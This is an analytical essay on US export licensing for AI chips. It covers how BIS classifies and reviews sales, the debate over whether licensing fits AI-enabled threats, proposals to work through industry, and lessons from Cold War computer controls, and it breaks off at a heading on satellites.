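# Export Controls on AI Chips: Whether US Licensing Can Address Threats Enabled by AI

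## How US export licensing for AI chips works

US export controls on AI chips determine who abroad may obtain the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Since October 2022, anyone sending the most powerful of these chips to China has needed a US license, and later rules have extended the requirement to more chips, countries and kinds of buyer. To get a license, an exporter describes the proposed sale, and officials review the item, the buyer and the intended use before deciding whether to approve it. The United States developed this method during the Cold War to keep machine tools, computers and other civilian goods with military uses away from the Soviet bloc.

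Critics doubt that export licensing suits the dangers that come with AI. To judge the dispute, readers need some knowledge of what a license covers, who grants it, and which event makes one necessary.

### The agency and its powers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs export licensing for "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods that also have military uses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, says BIS sets license requirements, screens applications against internal watch lists, checks how buyers use what they bought, and investigates violations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*.

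US export licensing for AI chips gets its legal authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act directs the President to rely on the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, among others, to identify threats and run the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It can act quickly because many of its chip rules are "interim final rules", which take effect before BIS collects public comments. Companies objected to this after the first chip controls. In its reply, BIS (2023) agreed that talking to industry beforehand reduces unintended consequences, but argued that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

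### What counts as an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as either a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Officials call the second kind a deemed export. Technology here means know-how, such as the information needed to develop or produce a chip. For example, a chip designer in California makes a deemed export by showing controlled drawings to a Chinese colleague in the same office.

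A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, for example from Singapore to China. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, so a data center in Jakarta may need a US license to sell its chips to another company in the city.

Supplying computing capacity over a network long fell outside all of these terms. BIS advised in 2009 that it was not subject to the regulations and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a third country even if it could not have bought them. In November 2026 BIS limited this practice but did not declare remote use an export. The license requirement still applies to the chips themselves, and it now covers chips that go to, or start serving as, a data center that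 supplies large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

### Classifying the goods

Suppose a server maker in Texas agrees to sell 100 servers, each holding eight Nvidia H200 chips, to a cloud company in Shanghai. (The sale is invented; the H200 is a real data center chip.)

The seller's first job is to find the goods on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code that starts with a digit for the category, 3 for electronics and 4 for computers, and a letter for the type of thing, A for equipment. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090. The servers are therefore 4A090 items if the chips inside are powerful enough, and BIS measures that with a figure called total processing performance, or TPP:

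TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Chips can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a raw count of operations would depend on which format the maker advertised. Multiplying the count by the bit length largely offsets this difference. If the formats still give different results, the highest one counts.

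NVIDIA (2024) lists the H200's speed as 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which a footnote says is "with sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros arranged in a set pattern, and it doubles the listed speed. BIS counts the speed without it, which is 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit format gives the same result. The data sheet lists 1,979 trillion with sparsity, so the speed without it is 989.5 trillion, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The best 64-bit rate is 67 trillion, which gives only 4,288 and so does not matter. Anyone who multiplies the printed 16-bit figure by 16 without halving it first gets 31,664, twice the correct value.

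The top tier of the control list, 3A090.a, starts at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The H200's TPP is more than three times that threshold, and servers containing H200s are classified under 4A090.

### Whether the sale needs a license, and how officials will judge it

License requirements are separate from review policies, though news reports often conflate the two. A license requirement determines whether a seller must apply for a license. Officials then consider the application under a review policy, which sets whether they lean toward approval or denial.

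The Shanghai sale needs a license because China is in Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo. If the cloud company's German subsidiary bought the same servers for a building in Frankfurt, the seller would still have to apply, because since November 2023 the requirement has depended on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme, moved this headquarters provision to a different section of the regulations, and BIS then announced that it would not enforce that rule. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did, about a year after the announcement.

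Under the 2023 rule, applications to send such chips to China faced a presumption of denial, meaning officials would refuse unless the applicant gave them a strong reason not to. In January 2026, BIS changed this to case-by-case review for chips below two limits, which the law firm Pillsbury gives as a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but its TPP would have been well over the limit if counted with sparsity.

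For case-by-case review under the January rule from BIS (2026), the Texas seller must certify that the United States has enough supply of the chip and that making more for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. These two certifications concern American supply rather than anything the buyer might do with the servers. The seller must also certify that the buyer has shown adequate security procedures and that an independent party in the United States tests the chips to verify their performance.

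### From application to delivery

The seller files the license application electronically. As of August 2026, the form also asked for the order's combined TPP, which in this example is 800 × 15,832, or about 12.7 million.

BIS's *Part 750* sets out how license applications are processed. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS checks the item's classification and, unless it can resolve the application immediately, refers it to the Departments of Defense, Energy, and State. Defense is concerned mainly with items controlled for national security and regional stability, Energy with nuclear proliferation, and State with a wider range that includes both. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite its legal basis, and one that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection.

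If the departments disagree about an application, it goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair, a Commerce official, hears the other departments and then decides alone. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by vote. Further appeals go to the Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Secretary of Commerce, and then to the President. The rules still list the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency as a participant in this process, although it closed in 1999.

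This whole process must end within 90 days, in either a decision or a referral to the President. The 90 days don't include time when the applicant is answering questions or negotiating conditions, when US officials are checking the buyer on site, or when foreign governments are giving assurances, so an applicant can wait far longer.

If BIS grants the license, it covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. It also carries any conditions the departments attached, such as a ban on resale, and the Texas company has to pass these on to the buyer. A false statement in the application makes the license void from the day of issue, and BIS can revoke any license without notice.

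Supervision gets harder once the servers leave for Shanghai. The 2018 Act lets BIS carry out post-shipment verifications, in which US officials visit the buyer to check that the goods are where they should be. During these visits abroad, BIS officials are to follow the host country's laws as far as possible. In China, a check therefore depends in practice on the cooperation of the state whose military the controls are meant to hold back. An inspector who gets in can count the servers but will learn much less about what the chips have been used for.

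### Reaching sales that look harmless, or foreign

The hypothetical sale was simple in one respect because the seller was American, the buyer was openly Chinese, and both told the truth. BIS has several tools for sales that don't meet all three conditions.

The foreign direct product rule has the widest reach. Under this rule, US regulations cover a foreign-made item if the item itself, or essential equipment in the plant that made it, is the direct product of specified US technology or software. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, and a chip can go from the factory to a server assembler and on to a customer without entering the United States. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American tools and design software, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip in the world and gives the United States much of its leverage over chips.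 The version for advanced computing applies to goods "destined to any location worldwide", in the wording reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. BIS kept that worldwide reach when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

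The Entity List names companies, institutes and people whose activities BIS considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Sellers need a license to send these parties items that would otherwise not require one, including quite ordinary items. Each entry has its own scope and review policy.

Other license requirements depend on what the seller knows. An end-use control, for example, requires a license when goods will serve a particular purpose, such as missile development, whatever the destination. The legal definition of "knowledge" is meant to keep sellers from deliberately not asking. Since 1996 it has included awareness of a "high probability" that a fact is true, and prosecutors can infer that awareness from conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts, according to a post on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog. BIS tells companies to look for red flags. If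 a trading firm founded last month, with no data center and no visible customers, orders 800 H200s for a country where no license is necessary, the seller cannot fill the order without asking questions and later plead ignorance. This standard makes exporters do much of the government's investigative work, though a careful seller may lose the order to a less careful one.

Finally, BIS can send a single company an "is-informed" letter telling it that a certain item, customer or use now requires a license. BIS need not publish a rule or invite comments, and competitors may not learn of the letter. Under many of BIS's end-use and end-user rules, a company that receives the letter mid-shipment may not proceed until it has a license.

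### The threats BIS names, and two different aims

In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, the agency explains what all this machinery is for. (The text has "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.) BIS is worried about "advanced SI models capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities", and it gives these examples:

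- more effective weapons of mass destruction
- advanced conventional weapons
- coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption
- algorithmic theft
- weaponized disinformation

The 2023 rule also named high-tech surveillance, and put more weight on China's goal of surpassing the United States and its allies militarily.

The reasoning behind licensing is that chips supply the computing power to produce and run advanced models, which then help someone do one of the things on the list. Licensing therefore acts several steps before the harm occurs. Whether it makes sense to act that early depends on which of two aims one has in mind, and the official texts tend not to separate them.

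One aim is to deny a rival state large-scale computing power. Controls do not have to stop every chip to achieve this. If China ends up with far fewer advanced chips than it would have bought, its companies train fewer and weaker models and can run fewer copies of them, and a few hundred smuggled chips do not change that much. The November rule fits this aim because Chinese companies can still rent remote access to chips without triggering the new requirement if they stay below a TPP of 12 million, which is about 758 H200s.

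The other aim is to prevent anyone, whether a foreign army, a criminal gang or an individual, from misusing a capable model. The number of chips matters much less for this aim, because a single copy of the model may be enough. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so each eight-chip server in the hypothetical sale has 1,128 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model, also called weights), stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes and would just fit on one server. An American user could also run the model on a server in the United States without an export license.

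BIS's examples differ in how much computing power they require. A state weapons program or a sustained espionage campaign probably benefits from large amounts of it. Disinformation and some kinds of cyberattack arguably need much less, and people who will never apply for a license or buy a chip can carry them out.

The AI Diffusion Rule controlled large clusters of chips and added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models. BIS removed that entry in November 2026. Even while it was on the list, the entry could not cover every model, because published technology and software are not subject to the regulations. Posting a model's weights for anyone to download therefore does not count as an export under export law.

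## The argument that licensing is outdated, and the proposal to work through industry

In November 2018, almost four years before the chip controls of October 2022, the Commerce Department asked for comments on possible export controls for several emerging technologies, including AI. It received 245 comments by the January deadline. Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Export Controls in the Age of AI* that Washington was "defaulting to traditional, 20th-century policy tools". Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. Sophie-Charlotte Fischer was a doctoral student at ETH Zurich and was also affiliated with the Centre.

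Leung and colleagues compared AI with Cold War industries and concluded that the US government now depends on leading AI companies and has to cooperate with them. During the Cold War, the government supported strategic industries at home, and firms came to depend on its money. American companies also led the world in the goods that Washington withheld from the Soviet Union, such as radar equipment and aero-engines. In AI, multinational companies do the leading work and pay for it out of worldwide sales.

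The 2019 remedy was quite different from what later critics want, despite the apparent similarity. It consisted of better science and engineering education, faster visas for foreign researchers, and a vision for AI that other countries could accept, possibly including cooperation with China on safety research. Leung and colleagues didn't ask chipmakers to redesign their products or cloud companies to check their customers. Their remedy might help American technological leadership over decades, but it wouldn't stop imminent shipments of servers.

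### Three tests, applied to five things

Leung and colleagues judge an export control on three points. Whoever imposes it needs market leverage, meaning enough of the world's supply that a refusal to sell makes the item scarce. Officials must be able to control the item physically, which is easiest with a large object that leaves through a few ports. The cost to domestic industry must also be tolerable, which is a matter of degree because every control loses some company a sale. As examples of such losses, they cite American satellites and encryption products.

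They thought most of AI failed these tests, but they made an exception for the equipment and expertise needed to design and produce AI chips, because a few democracies still led there. The 2022 controls on chipmaking tools fall under that exception, and finished chips are a borderline case, so nobody can fairly use the article as a general argument against the current rules.

Chipmaking tools do best on the tests. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), the Dutch company ASML ships every extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, the kind that prints the finest circuit patterns, and 90 percent of the next tier down. These machines are large and stay in known factories. But Washington doesn't hold this leverage alone. BIS claimed authority over ASML's machines only until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls, according to *Reining in the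 Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The cost to American toolmakers is disputed. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Triolo expects the controls to cripple them.

The United States also has leverage over finished AI chips. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Supply also depends on very few companies. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, measures concentration with an index that adds the squares of firms' percentage market shares, with 1,800 as the threshold for a concentrated market. TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, and its share alone brings the index to 8,100 (90²). High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor,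 has three makers and an index of 4,174.

Physical control of chips is harder. An inspector can check a chip's serial number, but a crate of chips is small, valuable and easy to reroute. Export controls also cost companies money. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, cites a $5.5 billion cost to Nvidia from new restrictions on the H20, a chip it had designed to satisfy earlier US limits. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, 54 percent said that licensing delays had lost them business.

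Algorithms are a poor target for export controls. They fit on a thumb drive, and much of the valuable knowledge is in researchers' heads, so a government that wanted to control that knowledge would have to control people. Leung and colleagues noted that more than half of the top AI talent in the United States were foreign nationals, with the largest group from China. Lawfare has since put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading AI labs at up to 70 percent. A strict control on algorithms would bar many of these people from their own work.

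For model weights, the answer depends on whether the developer has published them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares published weights to encryption rather than to centrifuges, because anyone can copy them instantly. Unpublished weights are stored on the developer's servers, and keeping them there depends mostly on the company's security. Leverage is weak in either case. *Artificial Intelligence* puts the concentration index for model developers at only about 500, and Lawfare notes that Singapore's national model builds on Qwen, a Chinese model family. BIS never enforced its 2025 control on weights, so nobody knows what it would have cost.

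Remote access comes in two forms that the debate often confuses. One is renting distant chips, which are physical machines in a building, so whoever controls the chip supply has some leverage over that building. That leverage matters because the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that rented computing could add at least 60 percent to China's supply in 2026. The cloud market gives less leverage than chipmaking does. Its top three firms hold 63 percent of the market, for a concentration index of 1,410.

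Export controls are harder to apply to someone who uses a finished model over a network. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* observes that such a service has no inventory to count and no storage site to visit. Customers sign up with an email address, and cheap software can disguise their location. Only the company running the model can try to tell users apart, and it may not be able to do so reliably.

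### How the argument has developed

Later critics have taken the 2019 argument in different directions and disagree about what to stop controlling. *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued that US controls are outdated because the United States designed them when it had overwhelming technological dominance and still uses them as if it did.

James Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement (the international agreement on dual-use exports), goes further in CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, calling the controls "a relic". Lewis argues that countries respond to a ban by building replacements, and American firms then lose the market for good. But Lewis also credits the controls on chipmaking equipment, the part of the system that does best on the 2019 tests, with setting China back years. The essay recommends selling China chips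 while withholding the means to make them.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes the assumption that chips are the bottleneck. It cites widespread smuggling and the growing value of smaller models that businesses use for specific purposes. Most importantly, developers can now get better results from the same hardware through more efficient algorithms, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. Chatham House would keep export controls and add limits on the computing power available for training, restrictions on who may run which queries on a model, and checks on cloud users. Two of those three additions still depend on knowing who has the computing power, which somewhat undercuts the claim that a hardware-centered approach is outdated.

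Triolo complains that the controls lag behind the technology. In October 2022, BIS set the threshold for "advanced" processor manufacturing at 16/14 nanometers, a label for a generation of chip technology, when leading factories were already at 7 and 5. Nvidia then redesigned its chips to fit under the American limits, and officials changed the limits. This is a good argument against fixed thresholds but a weaker one against licensing itself, since an agency can update a threshold.

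A newer version of the argument concerns services. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign national could use two models from the AI company Anthropic. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) objected that officials had built export law around "discrete transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another". A model that anyone can query at any time doesn't fit that description, and it's unclear whether the export would be the weights, the computation or the capability. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) doubts that a system for controlling things can govern capabilities. The legal footing is also uncertain, since the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that Commerce had consistently held that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

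The critics are right about the awkward legal fit, but in practice a hosted model is in some ways easier to control than a chip. A chip's maker has little say over it once it reaches Shanghai, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it and cut them off at once. However, Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models down for everybody. A government can therefore control a service only through the company that provides it, and only as precisely as that company can identify its users.

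### Replies from supporters of controls

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, answers most of these points in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025). It argues that controls work because supply is concentrated, and China still can't reliably make the best lithography tools, high-bandwidth memory or chip design software. FDD responds to the charge that controls leak by arguing that they don't have to stop every chip. Smugglers deliver small, irregular batches at high markups and without warranties, while a company training a large model needs thousands of matching chips for weeks at a time.

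FDD also disputes Lewis's account of cause and effect. Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency official policy in 2015, years before the American chip controls. Girishankar and Borman make a similar point in their reply to Macchiavelli in *Back & Forth 5*, a CSIS-published exchange. They argue that the relevant comparison is between China's progress under controls and the progress it would have made without them. That's the right comparison, but nobody can observe what would have happened without controls. Both sides could also be partly right, since a drive that began in 2014 could still have sped up after 2022.

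FDD defends controls almost exclusively as a way to leave China with less computing power, and for that aim higher prices and irregular shipments count as success. These effects do little to address misuse of a single model. Even against China, the benefit may be temporary. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, accepts that controls can delay China but denies that they can secure lasting American leadership. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that controls will lose leverage if chip supply becomes less concentrated.

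Another reply is that the weakness is in enforcement. Liz O'Bagy of TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, writes that the challenge "is not a lack of authority" and asks Congress to give BIS more money, technical expertise and better enforcement tools. A former enforcement chief at BIS likewise called the agency's powers "mighty" and complained that its budget had not kept up.

This seems correct for physical goods. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that the government kept its underlying legal authority when it dropped the control on model weights. The claim is weaker for services, since even the November 2026 rule does not treat remote use as an export. O'Bagy's employer also has a stake in the answer, and the same article opposes bills that would require location tracking in chips and make cloud providers verify their users.

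### Working with industry at four points

Those who want the government to work through industry would start from the same fact as supporters of controls, which is that the supply chain is concentrated. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a chain in which companies design chips, manufacture and test them, and gather them in data centers, where developers train and run models. Including the software used to design chips, the chain has four points at which a small number of companies could notice or stop something that a customs officer would miss.

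No single author seems to have proposed all four as a program for the United States. The closest proposal is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which would put the system under an international council and keep export controls central to it. The American version combines proposals from people with different aims.

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes lighter export rules for chips with built-in security features, to give designers a reason to add them. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would instead require companies to verify that their chips stay in authorized places. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for more ambitious mechanisms that can detect whether a chip is training a model or only running one. It acknowledges that these have not advanced beyond prototypes and would have to withstand attack by a state.

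**Fabrication.** A foundry receives a customer's design before any chip is made, so it is a natural place to check who the customer is. BIS already relies on this in its foundry rule, which presumes that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a, the top tier of the control list, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule left manufacturers and packaging companies fewer ways to rebut that presumption when BIS has not approved or authorized the chip's designer.

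**Design software.** Three firms hold 74 percent of this market. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes loss of access to their tools as a penalty for breaking the rules. The United States took a blunter approach in 2025, using is-informed letters to restrict sales of the software to China during a trade dispute, then lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. CSIS reports that Beijing shifted funding to Chinese software makers and that its sense of urgency outlasted the ban. This is the least developed of the four parts, because the proposals describe cutting off access but include little about engaging the software firms or what they would do from day to day.

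CNAS (2023) warned that buyers who can't get chips could legally rent cloud computing instead. The usual answer is for data centers to identify their customers, and Chatham House proposes that they verify who uses the most advanced systems. O'Bagy replies that identifying the real user behind an account is difficult at scale, and that doing so would burden services to allies.

Other proposals concern how the government makes rules. Triolo wants a standing panel of industry experts to review rule changes, and Hoefer (2025), in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, would also consult universities, startups and civil society. Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement at BIS, also asked for help, saying that the agency "can't succeed by end-use checks and investigations alone", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official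 Says*. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, finds that the Commerce Department has since stressed enforcement and engaged less with industry.

All four points concern computing power, so working with industry at these points, like chip licensing, does not reach someone who has already downloaded a capable model.

### Objections

The obvious objection to working through industry is that companies have a conflict of interest. William Reinsch, a former head of US export administration, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that China is both the high-tech industry's best customer and its biggest threat. A company in that position has reason to guard its designs but also to avoid scrutinizing a large order. Reddie makes the same point about AI developers, who become gatekeepers for the government while competing for customers.

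A related worry is regulatory capture, because an agency that relies on the companies it regulates may come to share their view of what is reasonable. Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, sets out a middle path on chip sales with performance limits "acceptable to the industry". Industry knowledge would surely make such limits more realistic, but if acceptability to sellers is one of the criteria, the sellers have something close to a veto. Sellers also have influence without any panel. By Triolo's own account, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped persuade President Trump to allow sales of the H200 to China.

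The arguments for and against engaging with industry both depend on technical knowledge. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how BIS misjudged its first chip rule in 2022. The agency put too much weight on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable. It also underestimated how far a developer could get by using more of the weaker chips. Engineers at the companies might well have spotted both problems, but they might also have kept quiet about them, and an agency without its own experts would have had trouble telling that they were withholding anything.

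That expertise appears to be getting scarcer. Timura and Toussaint (2026) report in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that senior career officials have left BIS and taken their specialist knowledge with them. When the remote access rule came out in November, BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Hoefer also questions whether any agency can judge how much a new model adds to what an adversary could already do. Because that judgment is hard, Hoefer expects officials to drift toward restricting any model with a sensitive capability, a much broader approach that is easier to administer.

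### Replacing the license or relying on it

Much of the work with industry that some critics propose as a modern alternative to licensing seems to depend on licensing. Under rebuilding.tech's plan, chip designers would add security features to escape tougher export rules, so the offer gives them little incentive unless those rules exist. A foundry has to look into its customers because it might otherwise ship controlled chips without permission. A data center abroad has a similar reason to care who rents its machines. Leung and colleagues themselves stressed that AI companies don't depend on government funding, which leaves the government with less to withhold.

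Engagement might still work without that threat where a check costs the company little or serves its own interests. Hoefer notes that major AI labs have agreements under which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests their models before release, and a chip designer has its own reasons to keep its plans from being copied. Engagement is less likely to work where a company would have to give up a large sale. If a designer, foundry or cloud company turned away a well-paying customer without a license rule to back the refusal, that would be good evidence that engagement can work on its own.

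## What earlier controls on computers, satellites and encryption achieved

Both sides of the dispute over AI chip controls cite history. Leung and colleagues cited satellites and encryption as warnings, and Lewis added machine tools and computer processors in a CSIS essay. Supporters of controls can point to the Soviet Union, which never caught up with the West in computing. The cases are more complicated than these summaries suggest, and one figure, a fall in the US share of a satellite market from 90 to 56 percent, doesn't support the claim made with it.

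### CoCom and the Soviet Union

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that members met regularly in Paris, kept a common list of goods, and could block exports from one another's territory. A Soviet buyer refused by an American computer maker was therefore supposed to be refused in Japan too. CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to control.

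Soviet electronics were at least seven years behind by the mid-1980s, according to estimates cited in an Asia Times commentary, despite heavy spying and massive investment in Zelenograd, the closed city at the center of the Soviet chip effort. McLoughlin and Fergusson treat the "woeful state" of Soviet-bloc technology, which outsiders could confirm after the collapse, as a sign of CoCom's impact.

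But central planning might have produced the same gap without any controls. A Hoover Institution paper reports that American analysts mainly blamed internal Soviet failures, and that even studies designed to measure the effect of export controls found no substantial evidence that it was significant. This doesn't show that CoCom did nothing, because the evidence was poor. A National Academies panel noted that intelligence often arrived late in the policy process and that nobody could yet assess the latest changes to the controls. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) adds that upheaval in the Soviet bloc had made intelligence less available and less reliable just when officials needed it. According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, CoCom also had the side effect of making the Soviets very good at smuggling and reverse-engineering computers.

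In the best-known breach of CoCom's rules, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with eight precision milling machines, starting in 1982. The machines could shape propellers so accurately that submarines became much harder for American sonar to detect. The Soviets kept the machines, although police arrested executives and American military stores stopped selling Toshiba products.

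Eight machines were enough to matter because each could keep cutting propellers for years. In this respect they are more like chipmaking tools than AI chips, eight of which fill a single server.

What happened next is disputed. According to Lewis, Washington reacted by tightening controls on American toolmakers, which drove most of them out of business. Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues (2008), in *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, a study for the Pentagon, found instead that the toolmakers had lost exports because they had become less competitive, having chosen in the 1980s to concentrate on the US car industry and leave other customers to foreign firms. Their data went back only "more than a decade" from 2008, so it may not cover the years just after the breach. They also found that stricter American licensing was pushing the development of some advanced machines abroad,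 which partly supports Lewis's account.

Under CoCom, as under the AI chip controls, a few allied countries produced most of what the target country wanted. But CoCom no longer exists, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaves each license to the member concerned, so one member may sell what another has refused. The United States partly makes up for this with the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over chips made abroad. Another difference is that the Soviet Union traded little with the West, whereas China trades and manufactures around the world, so it has more ways around a ban and more money to replace what it can't buy.

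### Computer limits that kept rising

The nearest precedent for today's chip rules is a set of limits on powerful computers. In 1992 the Commerce Department set the licensing line at 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like total processing performance, the current measure, MTOPS was a peak rate on paper and didn't show how fast a machine would do a particular job. The main limits for countries such as China and Russia then moved as follows, in MTOPS:

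| Date | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 974-fold in ten years. It had to rise a long way because most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. That was 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit, which would have classed these ordinary office machines as supercomputers.

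In addition to faster processors, linked computers posed a problem for the controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system "ineffective" because it controlled machines one at a time. A buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster, where each worked on part of a calculation and exchanged results with the others. Clusters of readily available components had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. Running a cluster was harder than building one, because staff had to do by hand the scheduling and data handling that a manufacturer's software would have automated. The agencies never agreed on how much clustering mattered. The State Department held that it had made the controls unworkable, while a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer.

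GAO found in its audits that officials sometimes raised the limits before the market had reached the new levels, so technology outpacing the rules does not fully explain what happened.

The government relied on a Stanford University study for the 1996 increase. The study called computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS "uncontrollable" and expected the same of 7,000 MTOPS by 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence for these claims. Its own review suggested that China and Russia couldn't readily get unrestricted machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. GAO's *Export Controls* testimony on a companion report added that American manufacturers had reported losing no sales to foreign competitors in those countries. The increase sharply reduced the number of computer export licenses Commerce issued, from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997.

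In a similar case in 2002, a coalition of computer companies asked for a higher limit, and industry representatives told Defense officials that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which approached 190,000 MTOPS, would flood the market early that year. The President's report to Congress named ten companies as producers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making such a server. Commerce had not studied foreign supply itself, and senior officials told GAO that they lacked the resources to do so.

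This episode is directly relevant to proposals for panels of industry experts to advise BIS. A Commerce advisory committee that included company representatives reported the 70,000 MTOPS clusters in May 1999, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government weapons lab, confirmed the figure the following February. Industry then supplied the server forecast, and nobody in government checked it before acting on it. The history suggests that an agency needs people who can test what companies tell it, not that it should avoid consulting them.

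GAO also faulted officials for neglecting security, repeatedly finding that the legally required assessment of what rivals could do with computers between the old and new limits was missing or incomplete. In 2001 the National Nuclear Security Administration concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers, but the limit was already well above that. An earlier Energy Department study had found that an emerging nuclear state could design only simple weapons, for which personal computers were enough. Computing power therefore mattered a great deal to an advanced weapons program but very little to a crude one, much as it matters more for training large AI models than for misusing a small one.

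Enforcement also had gaps. GAO counted 17 computers that had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory (McLoughlin and Fergusson say 16), and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Russia eventually moved the computers to a commercial computing center in the same town. In China, where the government set the inspection schedule, Commerce had a backlog of more than 700 checks by January 2002. A completed check confirmed a computer's location but not how it was used.

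AI chip controls closely resemble the 1990s computer controls in how they measure performance. Officials again use a theoretical speed to set the threshold, and developers again combine many processors to get past the limits of one. An AI data center is a cluster by design, so controlling individual chips makes sense only if the controls also reduce how many a buyer can collect. The comparison is weaker on supply. A 1990s cluster could use the processors found in office computers around the world, which nobody could have withheld from China. The leading AI chips come from a few designers and mostly from one foundry. The 1990s experience would be much more relevant if ordinary processors became good substitutes for these chips.

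### Satellites and the 90-to-56 figure

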